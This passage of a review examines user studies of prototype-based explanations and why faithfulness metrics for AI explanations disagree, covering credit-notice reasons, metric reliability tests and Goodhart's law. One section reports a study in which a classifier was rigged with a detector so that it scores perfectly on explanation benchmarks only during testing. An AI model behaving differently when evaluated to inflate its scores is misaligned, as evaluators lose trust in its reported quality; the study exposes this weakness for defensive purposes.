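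In the agreement task, participants saw the explanation for one prediction at a time and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible classes and tried to pick the correct class. Kim and colleagues hid the class names so that participants couldn't answer from their own knowledge. The results for birds follow.

| Explanation | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Correct choice among four, network right | Correct choice among four, network wrong |
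|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | Not tested |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | Not tested |

On average, participants accepted 60 percent of the wrong predictions. If half the predictions were right, participants would judge between 52 and 60 percent of them correctly. Audit Accuracy, which is calculated the same way, was 85 to 93 percent for the landmark explanations. However, those annotators could read the predicted class, and recognizing what a question asks for is easier than identifying a bird.

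Kim and colleagues attribute the high acceptance of wrong predictions to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for a claim one has already been given. The same result could occur if people tend to say yes or expect computers to be right. The study had no group without explanations, because with the names hidden, participants would have had nothing to judge. It could have included a placebo, such as a heat map from a different photograph. If people accepted wrong predictions just as often with the placebo, the content of the real explanations would not be the reason they accepted them. According to *Position*, most user studies lack such controls.

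The distinction task reduces confirmation bias by making people compare several explanations at once. Kim and colleagues summarize the result as 40 percent accuracy, compared with 25 percent for guessing, but this average combines results ranging from 26 to 71 percent. With Grad-CAM, participants usually identified the right bird when the network's prediction was correct, but did no better than guessing when it was wrong.

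Grad-CAM may still have been faithful despite the low score on wrong predictions. Participants identified the network's wrong answer 53.6 percent of the time when Kim and colleagues asked which class it had chosen. The heat maps gave them some idea of what the network would do, which led them away from the correct bird.

BagNet's results show that a faithful explanation can be unclear. BagNet predicts the class whose heat map has the largest total, so a participant only has to find the map with the most red and the least blue. Participants found it for 50.4 percent of BagNet's correct predictions and 30.0 percent of its wrong ones. BagNet had the best overall score on FunnyBirds, where software reads the heat maps, but people have to compare the totals by eye, and the maps for the leading classes look alike.

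Kim and colleagues also compared people's judgments of similarity with the network's similarity scores. For ProtoTree, the correlation was only 0.06. For ProtoPNet, the rank correlations were −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in the other, and neither was statistically significant. The reported p-values are consistent with a sample of only about ten points, so the evidence of a gap between people's judgments and the network's scores is much weaker for ProtoPNet than for ProtoTree.

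At the end, after seeing their own scores on the task, participants said how much more accurate a network without explanations would have to be before they preferred it. On average, they wanted 6.2 more percentage points of accuracy for a low-risk use such as identifying birds, 8.2 for an automatic grocery checkout and 10.9 for a self-driving car. People evidently value explanations even when the explanations have barely helped them catch errors, at least when giving up accuracy is hypothetical.

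### A critique of HIVE's questions

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) raise objections to HIVE in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*. People interpret the points on a rating scale differently. The rectangles around prototypes often include more of the picture than the network responded to. HIVE also separated the prototypes by class and hid their similarity scores, although ProtoPNet uses those scores to choose a class. There was also no evidence that the participants knew how 200 bird species differ.

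The objection about rating scales applies to the similarity judgments but not to the distinction task, where people choose rather than rate. The study deliberately used participants who weren't bird experts, because experts could have ignored the explanations. The objections about rectangles and hidden scores are stronger, because people were judging a display that differed from what the network computed.

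Davoodi and colleagues replaced the ratings with a choice between two items, and participants could also answer "both" or "none". The images were photographs of birds, cars, and cats and dogs, with the most active area outlined instead of marked by a rectangle. In the first experiment, participants judged whether each prototype marked a relevant, identifying part of the subject. In the second, other participants judged whether a prototype and the matching part of a new image showed the same thing. In the third, participants saw the ten strongest matches for an image and guessed which class the network had chosen.

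| Network | Prototype acceptable | Prototype and match alike | Network's class guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | Not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

The middle column supports HIVE's finding about similarity and provides better evidence for ProtoPNet. Even with the more precise outlines, people rejected more than half of each network's matches. This was true even for TesNet, although people found nearly all of its prototypes acceptable on their own.

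People could get the scores in the last column without looking at the pictures, so these scores may not contradict HIVE. Each match came with a class number and a confidence relative to the strongest match. If seven of the ten matches belong to class 12 and three weaker ones belong to class 45, the answer is 12. ProtoPool's prototypes each belong to several classes, which makes this counting much harder, and its score is far lower.

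Davoodi and colleagues also used only images for which the ten strongest prototypes alone led the network to its original decision. On CUB, this was true of 12 percent of ProtoPool's decisions, and keeping 100 of its 202 prototypes raised the figure to only 39 percent. ProtoPool's 48.8 percent therefore applies only to its simplest decisions.

The critique improves on HIVE's display but does not overturn HIVE's main conclusion. Davoodi and colleagues show that people can often follow ProtoPNet's final addition when they see the numbers. They didn't test whether people can tell when the network is wrong, which HIVE's main tasks were designed to measure.

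### Recognizing a part and foreseeing a crash

Newer networks may have clearer parts. In *DisParQ*, Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026) describe an image network that assigns every location to one of at most 16 part concepts, chosen from a dictionary of 1,024. They asked 120 people about its concepts and those of PIP-Net and CFM, an earlier network that discovers its own concepts. Each person answered 42 questions in random order without knowing which network a concept came from. In half of the questions, they rated from 1 to 5 how consistently a concept showed the same feature, and in the other half, they picked which of four regions in a new image matched the concept.

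In the matching task, people picked the right region 69 percent of the time for DisParQ, 60 percent for PIP-Net and 53 percent for CFM, compared with 25 percent by guessing. They also rated DisParQ's concepts as significantly more consistent. The matching task is a better test of clarity than the ratings because people have to work out what a concept means and apply it to another picture. However, the 840 matching answers per network cover only 21 concepts, so a few unusually clear or unclear ones could account for much of the nine-point lead over PIP-Net. The study also didn't test whether people could use the concepts to predict a classification or find an error.

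In *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) asked people to anticipate the failures of a simulated racing car. The car's network chooses actions by comparing the current scene with one example for each action, such as braking or turning left. One group of 25 people saw these examples, and another 25 read only that the car had learned from millions of simulations. Both groups viewed 20 scenes and rated how likely the car was to drive safely. The car drove safely in the ten ordinary scenes and failed in the ten with new road types and red obstacles.

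Both groups rated the ordinary scenes similarly. For the failures, the group with examples gave ratings closer to the truth, while the other group tended to overestimate safety. Vamshi and Yang plot these results without a statistical test. General pessimism probably doesn't explain the difference, because it would also have lowered the ratings of the ordinary scenes. But the examples all came from ordinary driving, so anyone who saw them could notice that a red obstacle was new. Random frames from the same training runs might have worked just as well. A third group shown such frames would show whether the network's own examples matter.

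### Ten clinicians and 65 ultrasound images

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, used a real task to test whether explanations improve decisions. They asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate a fetus's age from an ultrasound image of its head. The clinicians judged 65 images without a model's help, then 65 with a prediction from an adapted ProtoPNet, and finally 65 with both the prediction and its explanation. At least 24 hours separated the stages.

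The clinicians' average error was 23.5 days alone, 15.7 days with predictions and 14.3 days with explanations. The improvement from 15.7 to 14.3 days was not statistically significant. Six clinicians improved when they received explanations and four got worse, with changes ranging from 7.1 days better to 4.6 days worse. The 95 percent confidence interval for the average effect, calculated from these ten changes, runs from about 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse, so the explanations could have a useful benefit or do a small amount of harm. Everyone also went through the stages in the same order, so practice could have contributed to the improvement.

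The network's own error was only 9.4 days. A clinician who copied all its predictions would have beaten the group's average at every stage, so any explanation that persuaded people to defer would have reduced their errors, even if it was false. To measure how far the clinicians deferred, Nicolson and colleagues used the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (first estimate − second estimate) / (first estimate − network's estimate)

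If a clinician first estimates 200 days, sees a prediction of 220 and changes the estimate to 213, the weight is 13/20, or 0.65. The group's average weight was 0.65 with predictions alone and 0.71 with explanations, a difference that could be due to chance. Nicolson and colleagues also counted how often clinicians relied on the network appropriately, moving toward its estimate when it was better than their own and not when it was worse. This share rose from 65.8 to 69.2 percent with explanations, which was also not a significant difference. Confidence rose slightly, but trust in the algorithm did not.

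Clinicians who called the explanations helpful tended to improve more (the correlation between helpfulness and the change in error was −0.74). One exception was the clinician whose error grew the most, who wrote that it was "interesting seeing visually how the AI concluded GA" (gestational age). None of the characteristics that Nicolson and colleagues recorded beforehand, including age and experience, predicted who would benefit.

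The clinicians normally estimate fetal age by measuring the head rather than judging the image by eye, and none had used heat maps before. Training might make the explanations more useful, but the study covers only first reactions.

### Ruling out other reasons for a good score

People can often predict a network's output without understanding the network, by answering the question correctly themselves. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants predicted how networks would classify short texts. The networks were right on 80 to 90 percent of the chosen texts, so a person who classified every text correctly would match their outputs just as often. The researchers therefore first had participants classify the texts without explanations, which gives a baseline for each person. Adding more texts that the networks get wrong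 would also help, because knowing the right answer would then be less useful for predicting the output.

Hiding class names, as in HIVE, removes another source of knowledge but makes the task less realistic, because a doctor who receives an explanation will know which diagnosis it supports. Even so, HIVE's participants were slightly less accurate when told what the ImageNet photographs showed. Kim and colleagues suggest that the names led people to favor heat maps that covered the object well, whether or not those maps belonged to the correct prediction.

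Another problem is that people who do well with a simplified display have understood the simplification, which may omit much of what determined the output. The ProtoTree in HIVE has 511 decision points and takes up to ten steps to classify a bird. Pilot participants found this overwhelming, so Kim and colleagues had people make only the last two decisions. For ProtoPNet, they left out the scores and weights. Nicolson and colleagues reduced this problem by removing small weights from their network and retraining it. The four prototypes they displayed then accounted for 80 percent of the network's reasoning on average, compared with 42 percent before. Other studies would be easier to interpret if they reported how much of the model's reasoning their displays account for.

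Confirmation bias may be worse at work than in an online experiment. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of clinical studies, links excessive reliance on AI to time pressure and to explanations that clinicians found highly reassuring. A study that gives people unlimited time could miss the effect of time pressure.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested whether more faithful explanations help people more. To remove prior knowledge, they invented line graphs with no real-world meaning and a simulated AI that sorted them into two classes by a known rule. Highlights on each graph overlapped the part that determined the class by 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent, depending on the group. The 200 participants practiced on 20 graphs, learning the AI's answer after each one, and then predicted its answers for 20 more.

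People predicted less accurately when the highlights had 70 or 55 percent overlap than when they had 100 percent, but they did no worse at 55 percent than at 70. The comparison between 85 and 100 percent was inconclusive. Improving a faithfulness score may therefore make no difference to users over some parts of the scale. Even with perfect highlights, only some participants did much better than chance, and some who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

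Participants' ratings tracked their accuracy only in the group with perfect highlights. Researchers seldom know how faithful a real network's explanations are, so when a study relies on ratings, they can't tell whether those ratings reflect understanding.

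## Why do faithfulness measures disagree, and how can one be chosen?

Baer and colleagues knew exactly how faithful their highlights were because they wrote the rule that the simulated AI followed. With a real network, researchers have to measure faithfulness, and two standard measures can give their best scores to opposite explanations of the same prediction.

Suppose a text contains three words, and a model scores its predicted class as follows.

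| Words the model receives | Score |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.90 |
| B and C | 0.85 |
| A and C | 0.65 |
| A | 0.60 |
| B | 0.30 |

One explanation cites A and another cites B. The first scores better on sufficiency, the drop when only the cited word is kept (0.30 against 0.60, where lower is better). The second scores better on comprehensiveness, the drop when the cited word is removed (0.25 against 0.05, where higher is better). Both results are correct because A alone is much stronger evidence than B alone, but B and C together can almost replace A, while the model does noticeably worse without B.

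Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, which tests whether attributions predict changes in the output, conflicts with both other measures. They construct a four-feature model and three explanations of one of its predictions, and each of the three measures ranks a different explanation first. Adding a feature never lowers this model's score, so the conflict doesn't depend on an erratic model.

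### Three choices inside every measure

To locate such conflicts, Shanklin and colleagues break a measure down into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a favorable response from the model, and how to combine the responses into one number. In symbols,

faithfulness = A[ℓ(ω)], with ω drawn from ν

where ν is the distribution of comparisons, ℓ assesses the model's response to a comparison ω, and A combines the assessments. Here are two measures in this form. Faithfulness correlation, which dates from 2020, tests whether attributions rise and fall with the measured effects of removing words or pixels.

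| Choice | Comprehensiveness | Faithfulness correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons (ν) | The input without the cited words | The input without a random set of words, repeated for many sets of equal size |
| Assessment (ℓ) | The drop in the score | The drop in the score, paired with the total attribution of the missing words |
| Combination (A) | The mean, here of a single drop | The correlation between the paired numbers |

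Sufficiency and comprehensiveness differ only in the first two choices. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight measures in this way, and each rewritten version ranks every pair of explanations exactly as the original does. ROAR doesn't fit the scheme because it retrains the model.

### One requirement with blanks to fill in

Measures that share a name can disagree for several reasons. People may have competing ideas of what they are measuring, as they do with fairness. They may share an idea but define its details differently. Or they may agree on the details but measure with error, like two bathroom scales that show different weights.

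Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness always means accuracy about the model's behavior, and that most disagreement about it comes from details this definition leaves open. The definition doesn't specify what an explanation claims, which alternative inputs the claim covers or how strictly the claim must hold. For example, the words "plot is dull" beside a prediction could mean that the prediction depended on those words, or that those words were enough for it. Someone has to choose a meaning before the explanation can be checked for accuracy, and the right choice depends on what the explanation is for.

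The argument is convincing for the eight measures, but it is easier to make because the framework admits only measures that compare the model's scores on different inputs. Shanklin and colleagues mention a rival idea of faithfulness, that an explanation must match the model's internal computation, but their framework can't represent it. That idea matters for networks built to explain themselves. The case for ProtoPNet, for example, is that it computes its class scores from the similarities it displays, which nobody could establish from outputs alone.

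### What a bank must tell a rejected applicant

The setting in which an explanation is used can settle choices that a faithfulness measure leaves open. For example, a lender in the United States that turns down a credit application must tell the applicant the "principal reasons". Under official guidance, these must accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored, but the guidance doesn't prescribe a method for choosing them.

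In 2022, researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method for choosing which factors a rejection notice names. They start with an approved applicant as a reference and change that applicant's factors to match the rejected applicant's, one at a time and in every possible order. A factor's Shapley value is its average effect on the risk score over all these orders, and the notice names the factors with the largest values. Shanklin and colleagues show that this method ranks notices exactly as a variant of faithfulness correlation would, so it depends on the same kinds of choices. They examine two of these choices, which reference applicant to use and how to treat factors that act together.

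A notice explains why the bank rejected an applicant rather than approving them, so the natural reference is someone who barely qualified. Three years of credit history seems very short next to fifteen years, but not next to the four years of someone who just qualified. The Wells Fargo method allows such a reference, although its published illustration uses a profile at the 75th percentile of every factor. Shanklin and colleagues point to an example in the guidance that compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. But another example in the guidance uses the average of all applicants, so the rules permit a reference near the threshold without requiring it.

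Factors that act together are harder to handle. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 points of risk (in log-odds) only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

| Factor | Shapley share | Drop in risk if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy credit use | 2 | 4 |
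| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list late payments and credit inquiries, but improving either of the other two factors would help the applicant more. If the lender had recorded the credit use incorrectly, the applicant would have no reason to check it, even though these notices are meant partly to help people find errors.

Ranking factors by the last column would fail in other cases. Suppose the model adds a penalty if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, improving only one doesn't remove the penalty, so both would score zero, just as "dull" did in the review that also contained "tedious". Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the setting supports a reference near the threshold but does not settle how to treat joint effects.

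### Some measures are also unreliable

Other researchers blame the measures. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, conclude that current metrics are "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". They trained decision trees on artificial images of circles, squares and crosses. A tree checks a few pixels in sequence to reach its output, so anyone can see which pixels it used. Explanations that cite those pixels should get perfect scores, but even the best of four metrics was 30 percent off.

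Part of that gap may exist because the explanation and the metrics measure different things, not because either is wrong. The tree shows which pixels it checked but not how much each one mattered, so the team measured that with impurity, which reflects how well a pixel separated the training images. The metrics test how much the output changes when the pixel changes in one particular image. A pixel that was very useful in training could have little effect on that image, and a low score would then be correct.

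In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) borrowed reliability tests that psychologists use to check whether different examiners rank the same people alike. They replaced the examiners with 10,000 small photographs. For each photograph, they used a metric to rank four kinds of heat map and the output of an edge detector that ignores the network. Krippendorff's alpha measures how well such rankings agree, with 1 for identical rankings and 0 for chance-level agreement. Values below 0.65 are often considered unreliable, and no version of any metric exceeded 0.48.

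Disagreement between images isn't necessarily error, since one method might really explain frogs better and another trucks. The effect of the replacement color is stronger evidence of error. Alpha was 0.48 when Tomsett and colleagues replaced removed pixels with the dataset's average color, and 0.22 when they used random colors. The network and heat maps were the same both times, so the random colors probably just added noise.

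Changing the order of removal even reversed the ranking. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, either gradient × input or SHAP, a method that approximates Shapley values, ranked first, depending on the replacement color. When the least relevant pixels were removed first, gradient × input ranked last and the edge detector was among the best. An edge detector gives low scores to areas of plain color, and removing those areas barely affects a classifier's performance. The low scores may correctly reflect how little plain areas matter to the network, but only by chance.

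### Harmless noise and harmful noise

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, test metrics by adding noise to the image or the network's weights. A metric's scores and its ranking of explanation methods should stay the same when the noise is too slight to change the prediction, and the scores should get worse when the noise is strong enough to change it. The overall result is the average of four such checks and ranges from 0 to 1.

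On ImageNet photographs, faithfulness correlation scored 0.48, while pixel flipping, which removes pixels in order of importance, scored 0.70. Much of the difference comes from the component that measures whether rankings stay stable under harmless noise, on which pixel flipping scored about 0.71 and faithfulness correlation about 0.34. The test compared three explanation methods, and two random rankings of three items agree on a third of the positions on average, so faithfulness correlation ranked the methods no more consistently than chance.

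This is a problem whatever an explanation claims, because noise too weak to change the prediction shouldn't completely reshuffle the ranking. The metric relies on a random sample of pixel sets, so a larger sample might help.

### Five metrics and one average

The M4 benchmark from Li and colleagues compares five metrics across many networks and explanation methods. The correlations between metrics range from −0.59 to 0.58. The −0.59 is a sign of agreement, because it relates infidelity, where lower is better, to a consensus score, where higher is better. Metrics disagree where their correlations are near zero. For example, the drop from removing the most important features first has a correlation of −0.01 with the consensus score and −0.06 with infidelity.

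The consensus score measures how closely an explanation resembles the average explanation of the same input across several networks. This assumes that good networks use similar evidence. If one network relies on an unusual shortcut, an explanation that correctly shows the shortcut will get a low score.

Li and colleagues standardize each of the five metrics and add them up. For the image network ResNet-50, Grad-CAM comes first with a total of 1.2, against −0.5 for integrated gradients and −0.7 for SmoothGrad. Grad-CAM's total comes almost entirely from one test, which checks whether an explanation finds a painted patch that the network was trained to rely on. Without this test, SmoothGrad would come first. The three methods scored 1.000, 0.999 and 0.998 on it, while random scores got 0.08. Standardizing makes the tiny gaps between the three methods count as much as the differences on the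 other metrics.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends using several metrics and reporting where they disagree. This is better than averaging them, which can hide both a serious failure and an arbitrary ranking. But readers still have to know which of the conflicting scores is relevant to their purpose.

Disagreement between measures is sometimes informative. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares attributions for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of changing those features. SHAP's attributions partly predicted the size of the effects (a correlation of 0.26) but not their direction (−0.05). The weights of a linear probe predicted direction better (0.41). Someone who wants to find influential features should therefore prefer a different method from someone who wants to know which way to change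 them, even if both measurements are perfect.

### Why the tests of metrics go in a circle

To test whether a metric recognizes faithful explanations, a researcher needs explanations already known to be faithful. If another metric is used to choose them, the test shows only that the two metrics agree, and they may share a flaw. Hedström and colleagues call this the Challenge of Unverifiability. They conclude that without known answers, researchers can test whether a metric is consistent but not whether it measures the right thing.

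A metric can give consistent rankings without measuring faithfulness. In Hedström and colleagues' own results, the most stable ranking under harmless noise, with a perfect score of 1.000, came from a complexity metric. It measures how widely an explanation spreads its attributions, without using the network at all.

Faithfulness metrics can be tested without circularity on constructed cases, such as the explanations that Zheng and colleagues degraded with noise or the graph networks that Azzolin and colleagues trained to highlight irrelevant nodes in their explanations. A metric that fails on such cases is unreliable for that kind of network, whatever the user's purpose. Even a metric that passes may miss the subtler differences between serious explanations of a real network.

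### When the score becomes the goal

*DeepFaith* (2025) combines ten faithfulness metrics in a single framework and uses it to train a system that produces explanations. This should improve the explanations if the metrics are sound. But *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) warns that a score can lose its validity once people build systems to raise it, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Even if a score has been shown to track quality among existing systems, it may not do so among new systems designed around it.

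Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) give an extreme example of this in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. They added a detector to a film review classifier to recognize whether an input is a complete review, only the cited words, or the review without them. The classifier handles complete reviews as before. The detector sets the probability of the predicted class to 1 when it finds only the cited words, and to 0 when those words are missing.

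| Source of the explanation | Comprehensiveness before | Comprehensiveness after |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

After the change, predictions and explanations for complete reviews stayed the same, but random words scored higher than LIME had before it. Hsia and colleagues also got the best possible scores on EVAL-X with explanations that only encode the label, even though EVAL-X was designed to catch such explanations.

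In a sense, comprehensiveness still measures correctly, because the altered classifier's output collapses when the cited words are missing. But this happens only during the test, so it doesn't show how the classifier handles a complete review.

A network trained for high comprehensiveness might achieve it by becoming sensitive to any missing word, even if nobody intended this. Comparing the effect of removing the explanation's words with that of removing random words would reveal the problem. Keeping at least one measure out of training also helps, preferably one that removes evidence in a different way.

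### Choosing for a bank, a developer and a doctor

The three choices in Shanklin and colleagues' framework can serve as a checklist. The table shows one possible set of choices for each of three uses.

| | Bank's notice | Developer looking for a shortcut | Doctor checking a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim to test | Improving the named factors would reduce the risk score most | The suspected feature can change predictions by itself | The diagnosis depended on the marked region, and nothing outside it would overturn the result |
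| Comparisons | Set the named factors to the values of someone who barely qualified | Add the feature to inputs that lack it | Replace the marked region with healthy tissue, then replace different parts of the surroundings |
| Favorable response | A large drop in risk | A change toward the class that the feature is suspected of signaling | A large change for the region and a small one for the surroundings |
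| Combination | None, because each applicant gets a separate notice | The share of predictions that change | The worst case for this patient |

The bank's measure is a form of comprehensiveness with realistic replacements. It considers the named factors together, so it gives a different answer in the earlier example than either column of that table. Improving late payments and credit inquiries lowers the risk by 5.5 points, while improving credit history and credit use lowers it by only 4 because they share a single penalty. The best pair is late payments with either credit history or credit use, which lowers the risk by 7 points. Since the guidance forbids leaving out a principal reason, the bank should probably name late payments, credit history and credit use, even though the third factor adds nothing to the score.

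Comprehensiveness would be a poor choice for the developer. Suppose word A in the opening example is a shortcut, such as the name of a website that mostly reviews bad films. Deleting it lowers the score by only 0.05, so it seems harmless. Sufficiency better reveals the shortcut, because A alone produces a score of 0.60. An even better test is to add the name to ordinary reviews, since the model then receives nearly natural text. The developer should count how many predictions change, because a small average effect could hide a few reviews in which the name decides the result. The consensus score would be the worst choice, because it penalizes explanations that reveal an unusual shortcut.

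A method's average score is of limited use to the doctor, who has one patient. Tomsett and colleagues found low values of alpha, so the best method on average may not be the best for this image. The doctor also needs to know whether the marked region was necessary and whether it was enough. Suppose a network gives a chest X-ray a 0.92 probability of pneumonia and marks a shadow on the lung. Replacing the shadow with healthy tissue lowers the probability to 0.25, so the diagnosis did depend on the shadow. The software then keeps the shadow and replaces different parts of the surroundings with tissue that a radiologist has judged realistic. Two replacements give 0.90 and 0.88, but the third, which removes a text marker in the corner of the film, gives 0.40. The average of 0.73 would still favor pneumonia, but the worst case shows that the network also relied on the marker.
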